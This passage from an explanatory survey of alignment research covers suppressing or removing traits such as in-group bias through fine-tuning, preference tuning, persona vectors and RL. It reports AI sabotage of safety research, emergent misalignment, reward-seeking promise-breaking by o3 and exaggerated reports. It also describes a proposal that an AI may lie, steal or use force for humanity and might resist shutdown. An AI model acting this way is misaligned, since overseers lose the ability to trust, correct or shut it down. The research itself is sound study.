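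As a further safeguard, he suggests having several models check one another. If each acted on human motives 1% of the time, independently of the others, then at least two out of three would do so at once in:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

of cases. But a commenter pointed out that models trained on the same flawed data would make the same mistakes at the same time, and Dearnaley added this to his list of problems. In-group bias could easily cause such a shared mistake. If the people and models who write the AI passages consistently give their own countries the benefit of the doubt, every copy will learn that this is how a fair AI behaves. Dearnaley hopes that a roughly good first model would help to find flaws like this and improve the data for the next one. The commenter replied that a model trained on such errors is less likely than usual to notice them.

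Some evidence suggests that a model's good conduct can stay tied to one character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in a fictional test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They also found that models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and that Claude Opus 4.5 still did this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who has a related worry that models may behave worse once they classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because the training text describes such AIs far more negatively.

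To test whether human group loyalty carries over into the AI role, researchers could train one model on tagged passages like the Harbour and Vale example and another on the same passages without tags. Each model would then divide bonuses between two offices, once in the human role and once in the AI role. If the tags work, the first model should accurately predict a human manager's favouritism in the human role and show little favouritism in the AI role. Adding Chen's scripted histories would make the test harder, since the model would have to keep to the AI role while everyone else in the conversation favours one side.

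### An AI that wants nothing for itself

Like Russell's coffee robot, even a perfectly selfless AI might resist being switched off, so that it could keep helping humanity. Dearnaley expects his AI to accept being switched off if people can convince it that it is faulty and a danger to humanity. But an AI with faulty judgment might be hard to convince. He would also let it lie, steal or use force when that served humanity as a whole, as societies sometimes allow police officers and spies to do. He intends both behaviors as part of his design and accepts that others may disagree.

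One commenter would prefer an AI that follows instructions, so that people could correct it if the first attempt went wrong. Dearnaley replies that AIs obeying rival groups could lead to a war. He adds that his method does not depend on his choice of goal, so developers who want an AI that always lets people switch it off could write AI characters who do that. But he worries that an AI with two basic goals would have to decide which comes first when they conflict.

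Anthropic's stories aim for a less selfless character than Dearnaley's. Many show an AI with good "mental health", which sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues chose these skills because a model's knowledge of characters comes largely from human psychology, and they hoped the AI would generalise as a healthy person might. Such an AI might be easier for a model to learn, since human text contains many healthy people and few completely selfless ones. But it might also bring back some of the self-concern that Dearnaley wanted to leave in the human role.

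## Changing dispositions by fine-tuning and steering

Suppose a developer's finished assistant favours the Leeds office over the Bristol office. Changing its pretraining would be expensive, but she can fine-tune the assistant or steer it while it runs. Either method might stop the favouritism from appearing in her tests without removing it permanently.

### Removal and suppression

*Removing* a disposition means changing a model so that it no longer has what it needs to produce the behaviour, while *suppressing* it means stopping the behaviour but leaving its basis in the parameters. If an assistant now splits bonuses fairly, its disposition to split them unfairly may have been either removed or suppressed.

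The developer can train the assistant further on something harmless, such as recipes, and test it again. If the favouritism returns, the earlier fine-tuning had only suppressed it. She can also test the assistant under pressure, with a jailbreak or a conversation history in which every manager backs his own office. And she can test it on a new task, such as drawing up a holiday rota, because it may have learned to be fair only about bonuses.

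The pressure test can mislead her, since a model with no bias of its own may copy the managers in the history. She also needs to compare the assistant with a model that never had the trait. If that model picks up favouritism after 2,000 partisan training examples and the treated assistant picks it up after 50, the assistant probably kept most of what it needed to show favouritism.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) shows that a trait can fade faster from a model's answers than from its internal activations. The experiment followed a harmless trait, an interest in owls, through ten generations of models. The original model learned it from text about owls, and later generations trained only on numbers. The share of answers that expressed the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. At that point, a probe of the models' activations still measured the trait at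 47% to 58% of the teacher model's level. A developer who looked only at the answers would have underestimated how much of the trait was left.

Removing in-group bias completely may not be a sensible aim. An assistant that could no longer represent favouritism would be a poor mediator between two villages. For most purposes, it would be enough to suppress the bias reliably while leaving the assistant's ability to represent favouritism intact.

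### Drifting back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuning is easy to undo because it uses so little data compared with pretraining. They treat a model as a program for compressing text and derive a rule for what happens when later training disturbs it. If n is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much worse the model becomes at matching it, then roughly:

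n(pretraining) × Δ(pretraining) = n(fine-tuning) × Δ(fine-tuning)

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, a disturbance should damage what the model learned in fine-tuning about 10,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The derivation assumes that text follows a particular statistical distribution, which they have not confirmed.

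In their first experiment, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier ones' answers always gave a lower training loss, which they take as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. Some of the differences were tiny, though, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

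The second experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers were the safest at first, but they deteriorated fastest after a small number of unsafe examples and ended up less safe than the others. The same thing happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, up to seven billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

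The second stage of training deliberately opposed the first, so this test doesn't show what harmless further training would do. Ji and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. None of their experiments involved group loyalty, and the models are old. But if the result holds for in-group bias, a developer can't secure an assistant's fairness just by adding more examples of fair decisions. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data as one remedy, but consider it expensive.

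### Preference tuning and written characters

Preference tuning starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. For the biased assistant, the preferred answer might divide the bonuses equally and the rejected one might give Leeds more. In a common version, direct preference optimisation, the training program compares each answer's probability under the current model, p, with its probability before tuning, p₀:

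margin = log[p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

loss = −log[1 / (1 + e^(−β × margin))]

The setting β controls how strongly the tuning holds the model to its original behaviour. At the start, the margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If the probability of the equal split doubles and the probability of the biased split halves, the margin rises to about 1.39 and the loss falls to about 0.22 with β = 1.

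This calculation doesn't require the model to lose whatever produced the biased answer. Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used the method to make GPT-2 less toxic and then examined its parameters. The parts that promoted toxic words had hardly changed. The model had learned to avoid activating them, and the researchers brought the toxicity back by enlarging a few parameters. This is a clear case of suppression, though in a very old model.

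The benefits and drawbacks of preference tuning vary a lot. In Li and colleagues' toxicity experiments, it reduced toxicity only a little in the model trained on clean text and much more in the one trained partly on 4chan posts. The drawbacks may not show up in ordinary tests of ability, since the assistants that Shapira and colleagues studied had become worse than their base models at predicting how people bargain and retaliate.

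*Character training* uses similar tools to teach a whole personality from a written description. Sharan Maiya and colleagues (2025) published a method in *Open Character Training*:

1. The developer writes a short list of first-person statements about the character.
2. A stronger model reads the list and answers a set of prompts in character.
3. The model in training answers the same prompts without the list, and preference tuning favours the stronger model's answers.
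4. The tuned model writes reflections on its own character and holds conversations with itself, and the developer fine-tunes it on these.

The researchers trained three small open models to adopt eleven characters, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. These characters were harder to break than characters produced by prompting or steering, and the models' scores on standard ability tests barely changed. The study did not test group bias. A developer could add the statement "I judge people's work in the same way whichever office they belong to", but a model that learns to describe itself as fair may still favour the Leeds office. Baines and colleagues' dispatcher, for example, kept endorsing its charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

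### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found such directions automatically from a description of the trait. Another AI model wrote pairs of opposing instructions, such as to be malicious or to be kind, along with questions that might bring out the difference. The researchers recorded the average activations while the model answered under each kind of instruction, and subtracted:

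v = average activations(with the trait) − average activations(without the trait)

To weaken the trait, they subtracted some of this vector while the model ran, as Abdurahman and colleagues did with hostility. They tested malice, flattery and making up facts in two open models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. Subtracting the vector reduced each trait, but strong steering also lowered the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge.

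Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better. It limited the unwanted change and preserved more of the models' knowledge. If steering already pushes the model towards malice, training on malicious answers changes the parameters less in that direction, and the push disappears when the developer switches the steering off. The researchers also used the vectors to predict which training data would shift a model's character, so they could help with filtering too.

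A developer could look for a vector for in-group favoritism by telling a model to side with its own office in one condition and to treat both offices alike in the other, then taking the difference in the model's activations. That difference might also reflect obedience to a manager or ordinary helpfulness to a user, in which case subtracting the vector would weaken those too.

### Finding generosity inside a model

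*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can find a social disposition inside a model and alter it. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play the dictator game, deciding how much of $100 to give to another player. They calculated its gift from the probabilities it assigned to different amounts, so it could not reason first. It gave 46.4% of the money with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. People give about 28% on average.

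The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations under the two instructions. They repeated the comparison with eight other pairs of prompts that varied the sum of money or the wording, and kept only the features that differed in the same direction every time. From these they chose the 2,048 features with the strongest association, or 0.024% of the total.

To test whether the features affected the decision, they then kept the "generous" prompt and replaced the features' values with those from the "selfish" condition. Replacing 328 of the features that were more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 327 that were more active in tasks needing quick judgments reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features reduced it by 0.6.

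They also built a steering vector by adding together the feature directions dᵢ, each weighted by how much its activation aᵢ differed between the two prompts:

v = Σ [aᵢ(generous) − aᵢ(selfish)] × dᵢ

Adding this vector made the model give more under a neutral prompt, and subtracting it made the model give less. The effect extended to other games, including the trust game, in which a player decides how much to invest with a partner who may keep the profit. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted.

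This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same features for several social decisions. But the vector may represent fairness rather than altruism. In the ultimatum game, adding it raised the lowest offer the model would accept. A purely altruistic player would accept any offer, because rejecting it costs the other player money. The dictator game results also fit this reading, since adding the vector moved gifts towards an equal split.

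Zhang and colleagues tested the steered model for collateral loss on only three short reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, and found negligible changes. This shows that the vector does not simply raise every number the model writes, but three puzzles are too few to show whether it harms the model's general ability.

Generosity is also different from impartiality. Suppose an agent divides ten points between itself, a member of its own group and an outsider. At first it keeps eight, gives two to the group member and gives the outsider nothing. After steering, it gives away all ten, six to the group member and four to the outsider. It has become much more generous, but it still favours its own group by two points.

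### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning for one trait, like steering, can affect another. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model expressed harmful views, such as that AIs should enslave people, in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

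In another version, users asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model did not develop the wider misconduct. It seems to have learned less from the code itself than from what the code implied about the character who wrote it. This fits Marks and colleagues' theory that post-training selects a character, since a character who secretly sabotages a user's software probably has other bad qualities.

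*Inoculation prompting* uses the same effect to protect a model. A developer who can't remove bad examples from the training data adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this by training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was left out. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training did less to make Spanish the model's default.

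Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method at Anthropic on a model that learned to cheat in coding tasks during reinforcement learning. The model also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, this wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call inoculation a partial remedy that can still lead a model to generalise badly.

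Inoculation might help with the small share of contrary examples that undid Baines and colleagues' charter training. If one fine-tuning conversation in fifty rewards loyalty to Leeds, the developer could add an instruction in those conversations to favour Leeds, but would have to find them first. A user who later gave the same instruction could probably bring the favouritism back.

Training in good conduct can also generalize. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate an OpenAI experiment in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved a model's conduct on several other tests. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, which improved in subjects outside its training and became more resistant to prompts that assigned it a bad character. Their results with other models were much weaker, perhaps because those models had less room to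 improve or needed better training data.

Given these experiments, it is risky to assume that developers can adjust one trait without changing others. Training an assistant to stop favouring Leeds might make it fairer in general. It might also teach the assistant that commitments to particular people don't matter, and make it less willing to keep a confidence. The developer would have to measure both its fairness and its willingness to keep confidences.

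### Traits that reinforcement learning selects

Boudry and Friederich compared developers to animal breeders who weed out aggression. Charles Darwin noticed that breeders who select for one trait almost always change others unintentionally. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same can happen in reinforcement learning and that an equation from evolutionary biology describes it.

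Let s be how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average value of ω is 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The change in the average level of the trait is then:

change in trait = average(ωs) − average(s) = covariance(ω, s)

This is the main part of the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. The full equation has a second term for traits, such as a pattern in the activations, whose score can change during the step. The covariance is positive if answers that show the trait tend to become more likely, even if the trait is not a grading criterion.

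The payroll agent that exaggerated its results can illustrate this. Suppose that half of its attempts produce fast software. It writes a boastful report after 80% of the fast attempts and 40% of the slow ones, so 60% of its reports are boastful. The grader measures only speed. If a training step makes every fast attempt 1.2 times as likely and every slow one 0.8 times as likely, the new share of boastful reports is:

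0.5 × 1.2 × 80% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 40% = 64%

Boasting has risen by four points even though the grader never reads a report. Measuring the software directly would remove the reward for exaggeration, but it would not stop boasting from spreading in this way.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters as it learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's hint, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The equation closely predicted how the influence of wrong hints changed during training.

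Their simulations also show that a trait can't spread if no answer displays it, because selection has nothing to act on. A perfect filter on human text might therefore prevent some traits from spreading later, but an imperfect one may only delay them. If each training step multiplies the odds of a rewarded behaviour by 1.5, a behaviour that starts at 10% of answers becomes the majority after six steps, and one that starts at 1% does so after twelve. In this example, a filter that makes the behaviour ten times rarer delays it by only six steps.

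Reinforcement learning can also reward strategies that have little to do with human rivalry. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with loopholes that models often learned to exploit without being told to. Højmark and colleagues use the term *reward-seeking* for a more general strategy, in which a model works out what the grader rewards and provides it. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward seeker and an honest model behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty.

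They separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded one behaviour and the company's leaders wanted the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. They put the beliefs into the training data because a model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. The measure is:

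grader gap = rate of behaviour(grader wants it, leaders don't) − rate of behaviour(leaders want it, grader doesn't)

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it could not finish the task without that tool.

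| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Grader gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn reward. The gap also grew on average across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was smaller and less certain on some tests, and the researchers don't know why.

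To check the method, they applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The average grader gap on one matter of style was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

All versions of o3 came from the same pretraining, so the increase between them came from later training. Human text may have supplied the idea, since it describes many students who study only for the exam, but reinforcement learning made the strategy more common. Safety training might have reduced it, though a reward seeker could pass that training by learning when graders check for honesty.

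Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare.

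Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates on one kind of task. All 1,000 can reinforce a trick that works only on that task. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, only ten can reinforce each such trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce the habit of pleasing the grader. Variety could favor seeking approval or joining the strongest coalition in the same way, if they were rewarded in most of the tasks.

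### Evidence on the three traits

The best evidence on in-group bias is indirect. Hu and colleagues found less of it in preference-tuned models, but those models also had a different prompt. Some recent models split points evenly between groups, although GPT-6 Astra favoured its own group after seeing others favour theirs. That result is consistent with a suppressed bias, but also with a model that never had one and copies whatever it sees.

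On coalitional aggression, Abdurahman and colleagues used steering to raise or lower the hostility of a model's answers, but they steered single responses rather than agents deciding whether to join an attack. A steering vector that makes an agent's language milder might not affect whether it follows its teammates into an attack.

Status seeking has the least evidence. The closest work is on steering vectors for flattery, but a model that flatters less may be just as eager to outrank other agents. Researchers would first need a reliable test, such as offering to sell an agent a useless badge. They could then fine-tune or steer the agent and repeat the offer immediately, after further harmless training, and in front of rivals who all wear the badge. They should also check that the agent still recognises rivalry between people and still corrects a mistaken user in public, because a treatment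 that stopped either would be a poor way to remove status seeking.
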